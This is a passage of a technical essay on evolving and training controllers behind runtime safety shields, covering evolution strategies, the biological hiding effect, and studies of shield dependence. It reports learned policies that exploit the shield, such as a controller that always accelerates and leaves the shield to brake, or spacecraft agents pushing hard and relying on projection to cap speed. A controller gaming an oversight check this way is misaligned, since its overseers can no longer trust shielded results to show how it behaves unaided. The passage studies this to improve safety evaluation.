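Without the shield, the search climbs to 8.31 m and stops 1.69 m short of the ledge. The fitness function has no term for safety, but copies that fall lower the average fitness, which keeps the search back from the ledge. With the shield, no copy falls and the slope is positive everywhere, so the search keeps moving past the safe limit. With a learning rate of 0.1 and exact slopes, it takes about 35 updates to get from 9 m to the ledge, another 180 or so to reach 11 m, and more than 2,000 to reach 12 m. In this example, the shield removes the margin that perturbation would otherwise select for. Without the shield, however,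 about one copy in 22 still drives off the ledge when the centre is at 8.31 m.

Some ways of scaling scores can carry the search further. Qiu and colleagues converted scores to z-scores by subtracting the copies' average score and dividing by the standard deviation. As the cloud moves beyond the cap, its scores become more alike, so the standard deviation shrinks along with the slope. At 11 m, the standard deviation is only 0.075, so with a large population, dividing by it makes the update about 13 times as long as one based on raw scores.

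A mediocre backup controller restores the margin. With the backup that drives 5 m, each copy that crosses the limit loses 4 points, so the slope becomes Φ(9 − θ) − 4φ(9 − θ) and the search stops at 7.89 m. With larger perturbations (σ = 5), the average score peaks at 12.2 m, past the limit. This is an example of survival of the flattest in an evolution strategy. Copies spread this widely can't stay near the best safe proposals without many of them scoring far below 5, so the average is higher at a position where most copies trigger the backup and score 5.

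### Do evolution strategies seek robust parameters?

The claim that evolution strategies favour parameters robust to perturbation comes from a 2017 study by Lehman and colleagues. They began with two-parameter landscapes. In one, fitness rose towards a cliff and was zero beyond it, much as in the unshielded ledge example. An evolution strategy with wide perturbations stayed on the high ground. Another landscape had a peak with a zero-fitness hole in the middle. The strategy centred its cloud of perturbed copies on the hole, because most of them then landed on the high ring around it. The network at the centre, which experimenters usually keep, had zero fitness even though most of the copies scored well.

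They then tested networks with about 167,000 weights that made a simulated humanoid walk. They trained ten networks with each of three algorithms: an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a gradient-based RL algorithm. They compared networks that scored about 6,000. To measure robustness, they made 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of each network, ran each copy 100 times, and divided the median copy's score by the original's. The networks from the evolution strategy were significantly more robust than the others. The genetic algorithm's networks were the least robust, even when the perturbations were only as large as the mutations used to evolve them, which were about a ninth of the size used in the evolution strategy.

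Since all three methods produced equally good walkers, fitness alone doesn't explain the difference. Lehman and colleagues measured robustness to changes in the weights and left open whether this brings robustness to anything else, such as noise in the environment. None of the runs used a shield. With one, the same tendency would favour genomes whose *shielded* score holds up when their weights are perturbed, such as those deep in the plateau.

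*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues, 2020) questions how special this behaviour is. The finite-difference method estimates a slope by changing the parameters slightly and comparing scores. The paper proves that an evolution strategy's updates and finite-difference updates become the same as the number of parameters grows, because random perturbations in many dimensions all have nearly the same length. Both follow the ordinary gradient at θ if σ is small. The ledge calculation still holds, because any method that compares scores a metre apart will detect the ledge, but the choice of σ is crucial. With σ = 0.1, the unshielded search would keep a margin of only 0.27 m.

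Later evidence makes the tendency look less general. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trained language models on small sudoku puzzles and found that for most of training, all 30 perturbed copies scored below the centre, yet the centre kept improving. Perturbations hardly changed the average score before training, but after 500 updates, copies perturbed by the amount used in training scored several standard deviations below the centre.

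If fitness curves downwards equally everywhere, perturbation lowers the average score of every sampled population by the same amount, so it does not steer the search towards any region. A margin appears only where moving changes the expected loss from perturbation, as it does near a sharp drop in fitness. Such drops may be common for controllers with hard safety limits, but nobody in this literature has measured the margin with and without a shield.

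### Drift in an evolution strategy

With one parameter, an evolution strategy stops moving when all its copies score the same. A network has many parameters, and its copies usually differ in score for reasons unrelated to the plateau. If one copy steers better than the others, the update moves all the weights in θ towards that copy, including those that only affect proposals the shield overrides. Averaging over the population cancels some of the movement in these irrelevant weights, but the remainder builds up over time.

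Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, worked out how much. In directions that don't affect fitness, the strategy performs a random walk, and after T updates with N copies of a network with d weights, the expected squared distance from the start is

α²Td/N.

They checked the formula on a language model with about four billion weights. The formula predicts a distance of 87 for 100 updates with 30 copies and α = 0.00075, and they measured 87.3. A gradient-based RL algorithm that reached similar accuracy moved a distance of only 1. In their idealised analysis, gradient descent doesn't move along flat directions.

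This is a reason to be cautious about applying results from gradient-based RL to evolution. A gradient learner that starts with safe proposals may keep them once they stop affecting reward, while an evolution strategy will slowly randomize them. The movement in any single direction is small, though, typically 0.0014 in that run, or slightly less than one perturbation. The total was large only because the model had so many weights.

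This kind of movement can still erode abilities that fitness doesn't reward. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained a language model on arithmetic puzzles and tracked its score on an unrelated test of common sense. The puzzle score levelled off after about 200 updates, but the common-sense score kept falling, to roughly 10 per cent below its best value. The common-sense score stayed stable with gradient-based RL. Shielded fitness doesn't reward a controller for being safe without the shield, so that ability could erode in the same way. The analogy fits best when the controller is already safe before shielded evolution begins, since one evolved from random weights may have no safe behaviour to lose.

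*Hyper-ES* (2026) identifies the same random walk and, in response, restricts the search to a low-dimensional space built from directions expected to improve performance.

### "Safe" mutations

Another response is to limit how far each mutation changes behaviour. *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to do this for large networks, where randomly changing every weight usually destroys what the parent could do. The method stores observations from the parent's rollout and calculates how sensitive the network's outputs are to each weight. It then divides each weight's random change by that sensitivity, so weights that affect the outputs more are changed less.

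"Safe" here means that the child's outputs stay close to the parent's on the stored observations. The calculation uses neither reward nor any measure of harm. If a controller proposes 11 m and its child proposes 11.1 m, the mutation is safe in this sense, even though both would drive off the ledge without the shield.

Lehman proposes using mutation methods that try to preserve the parent's outputs on stored observations for safe exploration. This can help when the parent is safe by itself, but a parent evolved behind a shield may not be. The method would slow the drift of the proposed actions that the shield overrides, since they are among the preserved outputs, but it wouldn't make them safer. The stored observations also come only from states that the shield allowed, so the method doesn't directly limit changes in behaviour in other states.

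### When a shield gives selection something to rank

In some tasks, it is the unshielded landscape that is almost entirely flat. Suppose a robot earns its first reward at step 100 of a course, any crash ends the episode with a score of zero, and an untrained controller has a 10 per cent chance of crashing at each step. Its chance of reaching step 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. In a search of 15,000 such rollouts, every score would probably be zero, so selection would have no fitness differences to act on and the population would drift.

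A shield that prevents crashes keeps every rollout going, so selection can rank controllers by how well they drive at the steps where the shield doesn't intervene. The shield may also connect good regions of the landscape. Lehman and colleagues built a landscape with a strip of zero fitness between the starting point and the best solutions. A finite-difference search stopped at the strip, and the evolution strategy crossed it only when its samples were spread widely enough to reach the other side. If the strip consists of controllers that crash, a shield can raise their scores and let the search pass through them to better controllers, which may be safe without the shield.

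This benefit depends on the controller making many decisions in a rollout and the shield leaving some of them unchanged. The ledge example has only one decision, so a population whose proposals all fall between 12 m and 15 m ties at 0 without the shield and at 9 with it. The benefit should also be greatest early in a search, when most controllers fail within a few steps. The same shield can misdirect selection later, when capable controllers approach the limit and the loss of the safety margin matters.

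## How a shield hides differences between candidate policies from selection

Selection can act only on differences that affect the score. Suppose two delivery robots work in a corridor with a speed limit of 2 m/s, and a projection shield cuts any faster command to 2 m/s. One policy proposes 2.1 m/s in one time step out of a thousand and 2 m/s in the rest. The other proposes 6 m/s at every step. Both robots drive at 2 m/s, arrive at the same time and earn the same fitness. Without the shield, the first would break the limit rarely and slightly, while the second would drive at three times the limit throughout.

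Exact ties like this one are the extreme case. An override usually makes the careless policy score a little lower than the careful one, for example because a backup controller brakes harder than necessary. But this gap is much smaller than the one an accident would have caused, and random variation between episodes can hide it. A shield can also reverse a ranking, as projection does with the 8 m and 11 m controllers in the ledge example.

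Running more episodes helps only when the shield has shrunk the gap between two policies' scores, and it makes a reversed ranking more certain. If each score in the ledge example had normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 m, the 11 m controller would beat the 8 m controller in 76 per cent of single-episode comparisons and 99 per cent of comparisons between ten-episode averages.

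### How many episodes a ranking takes

Suppose two policies steer a robot round a course, and both average 100 points when nothing goes wrong. Differences in the starting position and the floor make their scores vary between episodes, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The careful policy never triggers the shield, while the careless one proposes an unsafe action in half of its episodes. Without the shield, each of those episodes ends in a crash that lowers the score by 60 points. With it, a backup controller brakes, and the delay lowers the score by 4 points. The shield shrinks the average gap between the policies from 30 points to 2.

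If each policy runs n episodes, the probability that the careful one has the higher average is roughly

Φ(Δ√n / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Δ is the true gap, σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations, and Φ is again the normal distribution's cumulative probability. Setting this to 95 per cent gives

n = (σ₁² + σ₂²) · (1.645/Δ)².

The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so half the gap takes four times as many episodes. With the shield on, the variances are 100 and 104 (the occasional loss of 4 points adds a little), and each policy needs n = 138 episodes, compared with 4 without the shield.

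| Points lost per override | 20 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the policies | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Episodes each for a 95 per cent reliable ranking | 9 | 138 | about 2,170 | no number suffices |

At 138 episodes per network, the longest searches by Robinette and colleagues would have needed about two million rollouts instead of 15,000.

A genetic algorithm can tolerate some wrong comparisons, because a small bias toward the better policy can add up over generations. But random drift can outweigh a small bias. For example, a population of 30 might be half careful and half careless, with pairwise tournaments decided by one episode each. Without the shield, the careful policy wins 75 per cent of the mixed tournaments, and its expected share of the parents rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent in one generation. With the shield, it wins 56 per cent, and its expected share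 rises to 52.8 per cent. In a population of this size, chance alone typically moves the share by about 9 percentage points per generation, which is less than the 12.5-point effect of selection without the shield but much more than the 2.8-point effect with it.

Experimenters can reduce the noise by testing both policies from the same starting positions and on the same floors, so that luck affects both alike. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.9, about 14 episodes each are enough instead of 138. But the correlation tends to weaken after an override, because the two robots are then in different places.

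### Learning as a correction that offspring do not inherit

Biologists have argued about a similar problem since 1896, when James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning can steer evolution. Learning can make up for an animal's inherited faults and so change its fitness, but its offspring inherit only its genes and have to learn again. A shield likewise changes fitness but not the genome. Research on learning and evolution has found that such corrections can strengthen or weaken selection.

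The best-known case of strengthening is a simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987). Each genome has 20 genes, one for each possible connection in a small neural network. A gene makes its connection present (1), absent (0) or undecided (?). Only one wiring pattern is good. During its life, an organism tries random settings for its undecided connections and stops if it finds the good pattern. According to *The Influence of Learning on Evolution* (Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, 2009), organisms have up to 1,000 trials, and those that never find the pattern have a fitness of 1. Those that find it score up to 20, with a small deduction for each trial used. Offspring inherit the undecided genes, not the settings the parent found.

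Without learning, only one of the roughly one million possible wirings scores above 1, and no other genome's score indicates how close it is to that wiring. Hinton and Nowlan's evolutionary search never solved this version. With learning, the population found the good wiring after producing far fewer than a million organisms.

Learning helped by raising the fitness of genomes close to the correct one, so selection could reward a genome for being partly right. For a genome with no wrong genes, cutting the number of undecided genes from 11 to 10 raises expected fitness from about 5.0 to 7.9 under the scoring rule, because each undecided gene doubles the number of combinations to try. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

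Fitness gains become very small near the optimum. Replacing the last question mark with the correct gene raises expected fitness only from 19.96 to 19.98, since an organism with one open switch finds the right setting in two trials on average. Hinton and Nowlan noticed that selection put very little pressure on the last few connections, and Harvey later attributed the slow fixation of these genes to genetic drift. Learning therefore produced strong selection among genomes that still needed a lot of it, but almost none among those that needed little.

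### The hiding effect

Selection weakens when a correction made during an individual's lifetime evens out inherited differences. If innately weak individuals can catch up with strong ones by learning, their fitness becomes similar and selection favors the strong ones less. Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, in *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, credit Giles Mayley with naming this the hiding effect in 1997.

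Papaj's model of insects adapting to a new host plant, which Paenke and colleagues reanalyse, shows how large the effect can be. An insect's genes set its initial response to the plant, a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal. Each learning trial then closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to 1, and fitness depends on the insect's average response over its life. Without learning, insects with initial responses of 0.2 and 0.8 have fitnesses of 0.36 and 0.96, so the better genome has 2.7 times the fitness of the worse one. With 100 trials at the learning rate that Paenke and colleagues use as their example, the model gives fitnesses of 0.982 and 0.999, which reduces the better genome's advantage to less than 2 per cent.

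Learning often has a cost, however, and the cost can preserve the inherited difference. Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, writes the fitness of a genome i after learning as

F(i) = f(J) − C(I, J),

where I is its innate behaviour, J the behaviour it learns, f(J) the fitness of that behaviour and C(I, J) the cost of getting from one to the other. Suppose every genome in a population can learn J. They all earn f(J), so the only remaining differences are in the cost, and selection favours genomes that need less learning. Over generations the population may come to show J from birth, which biologists call genetic assimilation.

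Mayley lists several drawbacks of learning. It takes energy, the individual performs poorly while it learns, and it may injure itself through serious mistakes such as falling down a precipice. He also points out that these drawbacks count when an experimenter scores an artificial learner over its whole lifetime, but not when the experimenter tests it only after it has finished learning.

Mayley's equation also describes a shielded rollout, with I as the proposed behaviour and J as the executed behaviour. If fitness includes no penalty for interventions, C is zero and every genome with the same executed behaviour has fitness f(J). The shield also prevents the mistakes that would have reduced a learner's fitness most, including the fall. By contrast, C was not zero in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, which deducted fitness for each trial, and only this deduction favoured a genome with no question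 marks over one with a few.

### When a correction speeds selection and when it slows it

Paenke and colleagues derived a criterion that covers both outcomes. Let f(x) be the fitness of genotype x without learning and fₗ(x) its fitness with learning. The gain function is their ratio,

g(x) = fₗ(x) / f(x).

Learning speeds genetic change if the gain is larger for genotypes that were already fitter, slows it if the gain is larger for the less fit, and has no effect on it if the gain is the same for all.

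The criterion assumes fitness-proportional selection, in which a genotype with twice the fitness has twice the chance of reproducing. Learning multiplies each genotype's fitness by its gain, so it shifts reproduction towards the genotypes with the largest proportional gains. For example, if two genotypes have fitnesses of 1 and 2, the better one supplies two thirds of the parents in an evenly split population. If learning adds 8 points to both, their fitnesses become 9 and 10, and the better one supplies only 53 per cent.

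The proof also requires fitness to be positive. Across the range of genotypes in the population, fitness and the gain must each either rise throughout or fall throughout. Mutation must be symmetric, so that it doesn't push the population in either direction by itself. The result then gives the expected change in the average genotype over one generation, but predictions over many generations are only approximate.

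In an experiment on fruit flies by Mery and Kawecki, learning sped up the evolution of an innate preference for one fruit and slowed it for another. The flies could lay eggs on pineapple or orange, and each generation was bred from the eggs on one of the two fruits. In some populations, the flies could first learn to avoid the other fruit, which was laced with a bitter chemical. When the experimenters selected for pineapple, the innate preference for it rose over 23 generations from 42 per cent to 48 per cent without learning and to 55 per cent with it. When they selected for orange, the preference for it rose from 58 per cent to 72 per cent without learning but only to 66 per cent with it. Paenke and colleagues suggest that learning helps most at intermediate preferences. As the preference for the right fruit strengthens, the gain from learning would then rise for flies that start with a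 weak preference and fall for those that start with a strong one. They note that Mery and Kawecki also discuss other explanations.

The criterion applies to shields if fₗ is the shielded fitness and f is the unshielded fitness. In the ledge example, a fall has to be worth 1 instead of 0, because the gain is a ratio and its denominator can't be zero.

| Proposed drive θ (m) | 8 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
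| Fitness without the shield | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitness with projection to 9 m | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Gain from projection | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Fitness with a backup that drives 5 m | 8 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Gain from the backup | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Projection leaves the fitness of the safe controllers unchanged and multiplies that of the unsafe ones by nine. Suppose half the population proposes 9 m and half 11 m. Without the shield, the safe half supplies 90 per cent of the parents. Projection reduces this to 50 per cent, so selection favours neither half. The backup controller reduces it to 64 per cent. If the safe half proposes 8 m instead, its share falls from 89 per cent without the shield to 47 per cent with projection, so selection slightly favours the unsafe half.

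A shield can also speed selection towards safety if its override earns a lower score than the accident would. With a backup that drives only half a metre, an unsafe proposal earns a controller 0.5 points, less than the 1 point for a fall. Controllers at 9 m then supply 95 per cent of the parents.

The ledge example does not meet all of the theorem's conditions. Fitness rises up to 10 m and then drops, so it does not consistently rise or fall across a population spread from 8 m to 11 m. Projection also lowers the scores of safe proposals between 9 and 10 m, so the gain dips to 0.9 before it jumps to 9. But the argument about parents doesn't require fitness to rise or fall throughout. Under fitness-proportional selection, a shield shifts reproduction towards the genomes with the largest gain, which here are the unsafe ones.

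The selection method is a more serious restriction. The gain function is a poor measure of how much a shield weakens tournament selection, although it does identify the genomes that benefit most. In a tournament with exact scores, a 9 beats a 5 as surely as it beats a 1, so the backup that drives 5 m doesn't weaken selection against unsafe controllers, and adding 8 points to every score changes nothing. Ties and reversals still distort selection. With noisy scores, shrunken gaps matter again, but their effect depends on the gap in points relative to the noise, as in the calculation for the two robots, and not on the ratio of the scores.

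### Ackley and Littman's artificial world

In these examples a formula assigns fitness. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992), agents instead reproduce or die depending on their energy and health, in a simulated world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees for shelter. Each agent inherits two neural networks. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) describes one as generating actions and the other as evaluating the results and training the first. The action network's inherited weights change as the agent learns, but the evaluation network stays fixed for life, so it determines what the agent learns to seek or avoid.

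Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together produced more successful populations than either did alone. They then ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit. It eventually died out, which they attribute partly to an effect they call "shielding". Despite the name, the agents had no runtime shield, and nothing outside an agent checked its actions before they took effect. This was also only one population, so we can't tell from it how often such a collapse would happen.

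The original comparison also had no variance estimates, confidence intervals or significance tests, as Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) point out in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. They rebuilt the world and ran each type of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps per run. Populations with both learning and evolution survived for an average of 1,075 steps, compared with 1,015 for learning alone and 837 for evolution alone. This supports the claim that the combination works best, but most of the benefit came from learning. Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps, longer than those that only evolved. The runs were too short to test what happened to Ackley and Littman's population in the long term.

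### Where learning and shields differ

The comparison between learning and shields is limited, partly because learners inherit their ability to correct themselves, whereas an experimenter supplies a shield from outside. Mayley assumes that genes control how much an individual learns, so a population can evolve to learn less if learning reduces fitness too much. In Ackley and Littman's world, mutations can also alter the evaluation network and with it the goals that guide learning. A shield applies the same rules to every genome, and no mutation can weaken it or change what it treats as unsafe. Because a population can lose inherited good judgement but not the shield, the extinction of a learning population is weak evidence of what would happen to a population evolving behind a shield.

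A shield also works as well in the first time step as in the last, whereas a learner starts with its inherited faults and performs poorly for part of its life. In small simulations with populations of 100, Paenke and colleagues found that learning affected evolution most, whether by speeding it up or slowing it down, when fitness counted only the finished behaviour. The effect was weaker when fitness also counted the learning period, and weakest when individuals improved late in life. A shield resembles a learner that has finished learning at birth, so it should hide inherited differences about as thoroughly as a correction of that size can. Unlike a learner, however, the shielded policy itself doesn't improve. Unless the experimenter adds a learning rule, it proposes the same unsafe actions at the end of the trial as at the start.

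Finally, a shield lowers an individual's fitness only if the override happens to reduce the score or the experimenter adds a penalty. This undermines the hope in the learning literature that behaviour individuals first have to acquire will later become innate. In Mayley's account, this assimilation happens because learning carries a fitness penalty. Without a penalty, selection does not favour a controller that is safe by itself over one that the shield corrects at every step.

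Penalising interventions may not be enough either. Mayley adds a condition he calls neighbourhood correlation, which requires genomes that produce similar behaviour to lie close together. Evolution can then approach the innate behaviour through small mutations that each reduce the amount of learning. For a shielded controller, this means that small changes to the weights must be able to gradually reduce how often the shield intervenes or how much each intervention lowers fitness. If the only safe controllers are many mutations away and all the controllers in between need just as much correction, even a large penalty won't help selection move towards the safe ones.

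The hiding effect doesn't depend on any of these differences. It follows from comparing the fitness of the same genomes with and without a correction, whether the correction comes from a brain or from a safety filter. The benefit that Hinton and Nowlan found carries over less well, because a shield doesn't search for a solution. Their organisms did, so their success measured how close a genome was to it. A shield can still create fitness differences for selection to act on by preventing early crashes, but selection then favours better performance with the shield on, not necessarily safe proposals.

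## How evolved policies come to depend on the shield

If selection doesn't distinguish controllers that are safe by themselves from those that the shield corrects, evolution may produce a controller that behaves safely and successfully only while the shield is on. This is called shield dependence. It may do little harm if the shield stays on permanently, but it means that good results in shielded trials don't show how the controller would behave without the shield.

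Controllers can come to depend on the shield through passive loss, in which safe behaviour decays because nothing selects for it, or through active use, in which a controller scores better by relying on the shield's overrides to perform part of the task.

### The on/off test

Hamilton and colleagues test for dependence by freezing a trained policy and running it in the same task with and without the shield. If success and return fall sharply without the shield, the policy depends on it.

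How much a policy appears to depend on the shield varies with the measure of success. With the shield off, the soft actor-critic robots of Gadipudi and colleagues still reached all their goals but nearly always collided, so counting only goals reached would have shown no dependence.

Counting interventions in shielded runs can't replace the test. One early override may steer a robot away from an area where its next fifty proposals would have been dangerous, and the count for that episode would be one. A shield may also override a policy at every step for proposing a speed barely above the limit, which produces a high count from small violations.

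Testing saved controllers from several generations with and without the shield can help show how the dependence arose, which a drop in performance alone can't. If unshielded fitness falls while shielded fitness stays level, passive loss is the more likely explanation. If unshielded fitness falls while shielded fitness rises, the lineage may be benefiting from the shield's corrections. If unshielded fitness was low from the start, the lineage never had any safe behaviour to lose, which is likely when a search begins with random weights.

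### Passive loss and the vitamin C gene

Many animals make their own vitamin C, but monkeys, apes and humans have only a broken version of a gene needed to make it. One hypothesis is that their ancestors ate so much fruit that the gene no longer affected survival, so selection did not remove mutations that broke it. The animals then needed fruit, and selection favoured whatever helped them get it. Terrence Deacon proposed that such masking and unmasking of selection can link many separate genes into one functional group.

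Wiles, Watson and colleagues (2005), in *Transient Phenomena in Learning and Evolution*, used a simulation to test whether this could work. They extended Hinton and Nowlan's model with more groups of genes, a setting for the amount of vitamin C in the environment, and extra terms in the fitness function. At first, individuals that made the vitamin had an advantage. Later, the fitness benefit of having the vitamin shifted to the genes that together let individuals obtain it from their surroundings. When selection was no longer masked, it therefore acted on the ability to find the vitamin, and the population depended on an outside supply.

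The effect occurred only at intermediate levels of vitamin C in the environment. With too little, the ability to make the vitamin was never fully masked, and with too much, the abilities needed to find it did not become tightly integrated. The simulation shows that dependence can shift in this way, but not that it did so in primates.

A shield resembles an environment rich in vitamin C, because it protects every controller whatever the controller does. One would therefore expect safe behaviour to decay without any new ability evolving to replace it. Switching the shield off at the end of the search is harsher than a shortage of fruit, because a finished controller has no further generations in which to adapt.

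### How much safe behaviour a population loses

The loss depends on mutation as well as selection. Take the careful and careless robots from the corridor course again, and suppose that mutation makes one in a hundred children of careful parents careless but almost never does the reverse. Let q be the careless share of a large population, μ the mutation rate (here 0.01), and w the probability that a careful policy beats a careless one in a tournament. One round of pairwise tournaments lowers the careless share by q(1 − q)(2w − 1), and mutation raises it by about μ(1 − q). The two balance when

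q = μ / (2w − 1).

With single-episode tournaments and the same noise as before, this gives:

| | No shield | Override costs 4 points | Override costs 1 point | Override costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful policy wins | 75% | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| Careless share in the long run | 2% | 9% | 35% | 100% |

In the last column, selection has no effect, and the share of careful policies halves about every 69 generations. After 500 generations, the length of the longest searches by Robinette and colleagues, less than 1 per cent of the population would still be careful. Careful policies also disappear if an override lowers the score by less than about 0.35 points, because mutation produces careless policies faster than the tournaments remove them. A population of 30 would fluctuate widely around these averages.

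The rate of one in a hundred is an assumption. The real rate depends on how many weights the safe behaviour relies on and whether the controller uses them for anything else. If the same weights also steer the robot around obstacles when the shield is not intervening, selection for good steering may preserve them.

### Active use

When a shield overrides unsafe actions during evolution, selection favours controllers that depend on it. Suppose a robot starts at rest 10 m from a wall, can accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², and earns more fitness the sooner it stops just short of the wall. A controller that brakes by itself at 1 m/s² needs about 5.5 seconds. A controller that always outputs full acceleration needs only about 4.5 seconds with the shield on, because the shield brakes at the last moment when the robot can still stop in time. With the shield off, the robot hits the wall at 6.3 m/s.

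The reckless controller is also easy to evolve because it needs only a constant output, whereas the cautious one has to calculate when to brake from its distance and speed. Once full acceleration has spread, a mutation that makes the controller brake slightly early lowers fitness, so selection removes it. Selection therefore works against a return to safe behaviour, whereas a population that had lost that behaviour passively could drift back to it.

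This advantage depends on the task and on the quality of the shield's corrections. If fitness doesn't reward speed, the reckless controller gains nothing. If the backup controller brakes far too early and then creeps forward, a controller that proposes full acceleration loses time. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes such a case in robots playing a touchdown game. The policy trains with the same safety filter it will have in use, so interventions affect its play during training, and it learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. However, training does not discourage overrides that don't hurt its play.

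### Holding actions longer

In *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), a study of communication-efficient control, a policy trained behind a shield learned to act less often than one trained without it. Most controllers send a new command at a fixed rate, but these policies choose both a command and how long to hold it, up to eight times the shortest interval. Long holds reduce communication and computing, although the controller can't react until the hold ends. Before each hold, the shield predicts the system's tilt at the end. If the tilt would exceed a threshold, the shield substitutes a backup controller's command and the shortest interval. The policy is rewarded for stability and long holds, and loses 100 points for each override.

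Haroon and colleagues then removed the shield and the penalty together. The average hold became shorter in all three of the simpler simulated systems:

| | Average hold with shield and penalty | Average hold without them | Decisions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s | 0.37% |
| Cart and pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s | 0.04% |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.222 s | 1.96% |

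Control also worsened in two of the systems. The quadrotor's measure of sideways drift tripled from 2.33 to 6.99, and the corresponding measure for the cart doubled. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the policy can exploit the shield as a safety floor, committing to long holds without hedging.

This is weak evidence that the policies actively use the shield, because the comparison appears to be between separately trained policies and not between one frozen policy with the shield on and off. The cart-and-pole policy lost the most from the removal, yet the shield overrode it only about once in 15 episodes, so the benefit may have come mostly from training, where the shield and the penalty kept the learner among useful behaviours. In a more complex quadrotor simulation, the trained policy triggered no overrides, and removing the shield and the penalty left the average hold almost unchanged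 but roughly doubled the tilting.

The shield intervened more often when conditions changed. When the cart-and-pole system was 30 per cent lighter than the model assumed, the shield overrode 14 per cent of decisions and the system remained stable. When Haroon and colleagues fixed the pendulum's hold at 0.4 seconds and let the policy choose only the command, the shield intervened in 81 per cent of steps. The backup controller then did most of the balancing despite the large penalty, because the policy could not choose a shorter hold.

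### What the ablation study measured

In 2022, Hamilton and colleagues published an early and unusually broad study of how agents come to depend on a shield. They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, shield and training method. The algorithms were soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), both widely used gradient-based methods. One task was to keep a pendulum upright. The other two, one in two dimensions and one in three, required a spacecraft that started 100 to 150 m from its target to come within 20 m of it at no more than 0.2 m/s.

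The four shields switched to a backup controller or projected the action, each with an explicit or an implicit safe set. The pendulum task used only the implicit switching shield. The five training configurations were:

- no shield
- no shield, with a penalty for breaking the safety limits
- a shield without a penalty
- a shield with a penalty for each intervention
- a shield, with the algorithm learning from the executed action instead of the proposed one

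After training, Hamilton and colleagues ran each final policy 100 times with the shield on and off. These are the success rates for PPO with the implicit switching shield:

| Task | No penalty, shield on | No penalty, shield off | Penalty, shield on | Penalty, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

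According to the paper, agents sometimes learn to depend on the shield. The clearest drop is in 2D docking, and it is smaller with the penalty.

The pendulum result provides little evidence about dependence, because the shield never intervened in the final tests and switching it off changed nothing. Policies can still come to depend on a shield in this task. PPO agents that learned from executed actions kept the pendulum within its limits for all 200 steps with the shield on, but for only 65 steps on average with it off.

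With the shield off, the 3D agents trained without a penalty succeeded only slightly less often, but they broke the speed limits in about 71 per cent of steps. Their average return rose from −33 to −24, probably because their episodes were shorter and left less time to collect penalties for speeding. A return of −33 also means the spacecraft was speeding with the shield on, since no other term in the reward could lower the return that much. The on/off test is hard to interpret when the shield doesn't fully enforce its own limits.

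### Did training behind the shield cause the drop?

The study also tested agents that had trained without a shield, and many of these did much worse with the shield off too. The table gives PPO success rates in 2D docking, first with the shield on and then with it off:

| Shield used in the test | Trained with no shield or penalty | Trained with the shield, no penalty | Trained with the shield and penalty |
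|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, explicit | 0.60 → 0.47 | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.88 → 0.89 |
| Switching, implicit | 0.73 → 0.27 | 0.92 → 0.34 | 0.73 → 0.46 |
| Projection, explicit | 0.61 → 0.37 | 0.96 → 0.23 | 0.93 → 0.80 |
| Projection, implicit | 0.49 → 0.20 | 0.96 → 0.19 | 0.95 → 0.77 |

Turning off the implicit switching shield reduced success by 0.58 among agents trained behind it and by 0.47 among agents that never trained with a shield. Hamilton and colleagues say that dependence can form only in agents trained with a shield, but the drop alone doesn't show dependence. The unshielded agents in this comparison received no penalty for breaking the speed limits in training, so they had no direct reason to learn to obey them. Agents that trained without a shield but were penalised for violations succeeded in 91 per cent of episodes with this shield on and 93 per cent with it off. *Deep Reinforcement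 Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained behind a filter may rely on it, and that one given a filter only in deployment may never learn to be safe.

The projection shields give stronger evidence that training behind a shield matters. Agents trained behind them without a penalty for interventions docked in 96 per cent of episodes with the shield on, far more often than agents trained without one, but in only about 20 per cent with it off. The shield changed their action in 88 per cent of steps. Their episodes lasted about 330 steps, compared with 500 to 510 for agents trained with the penalty. The policy seems to have pushed the spacecraft hard and used the shield to control its speed. PPO's settings favoured faster docking, because they made a reward 100 steps later worth about a third as much.

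Agents trained behind the explicit switching shield can still depend on it for safety, although Hamilton and colleagues recommend it partly because it seems to cause no dependence. Agents trained without a penalty could dock once the shield was off, but they broke the speed limits in about two thirds of steps. With the penalty, violations fell to about one step per episode.

### Chance and the choice of algorithm

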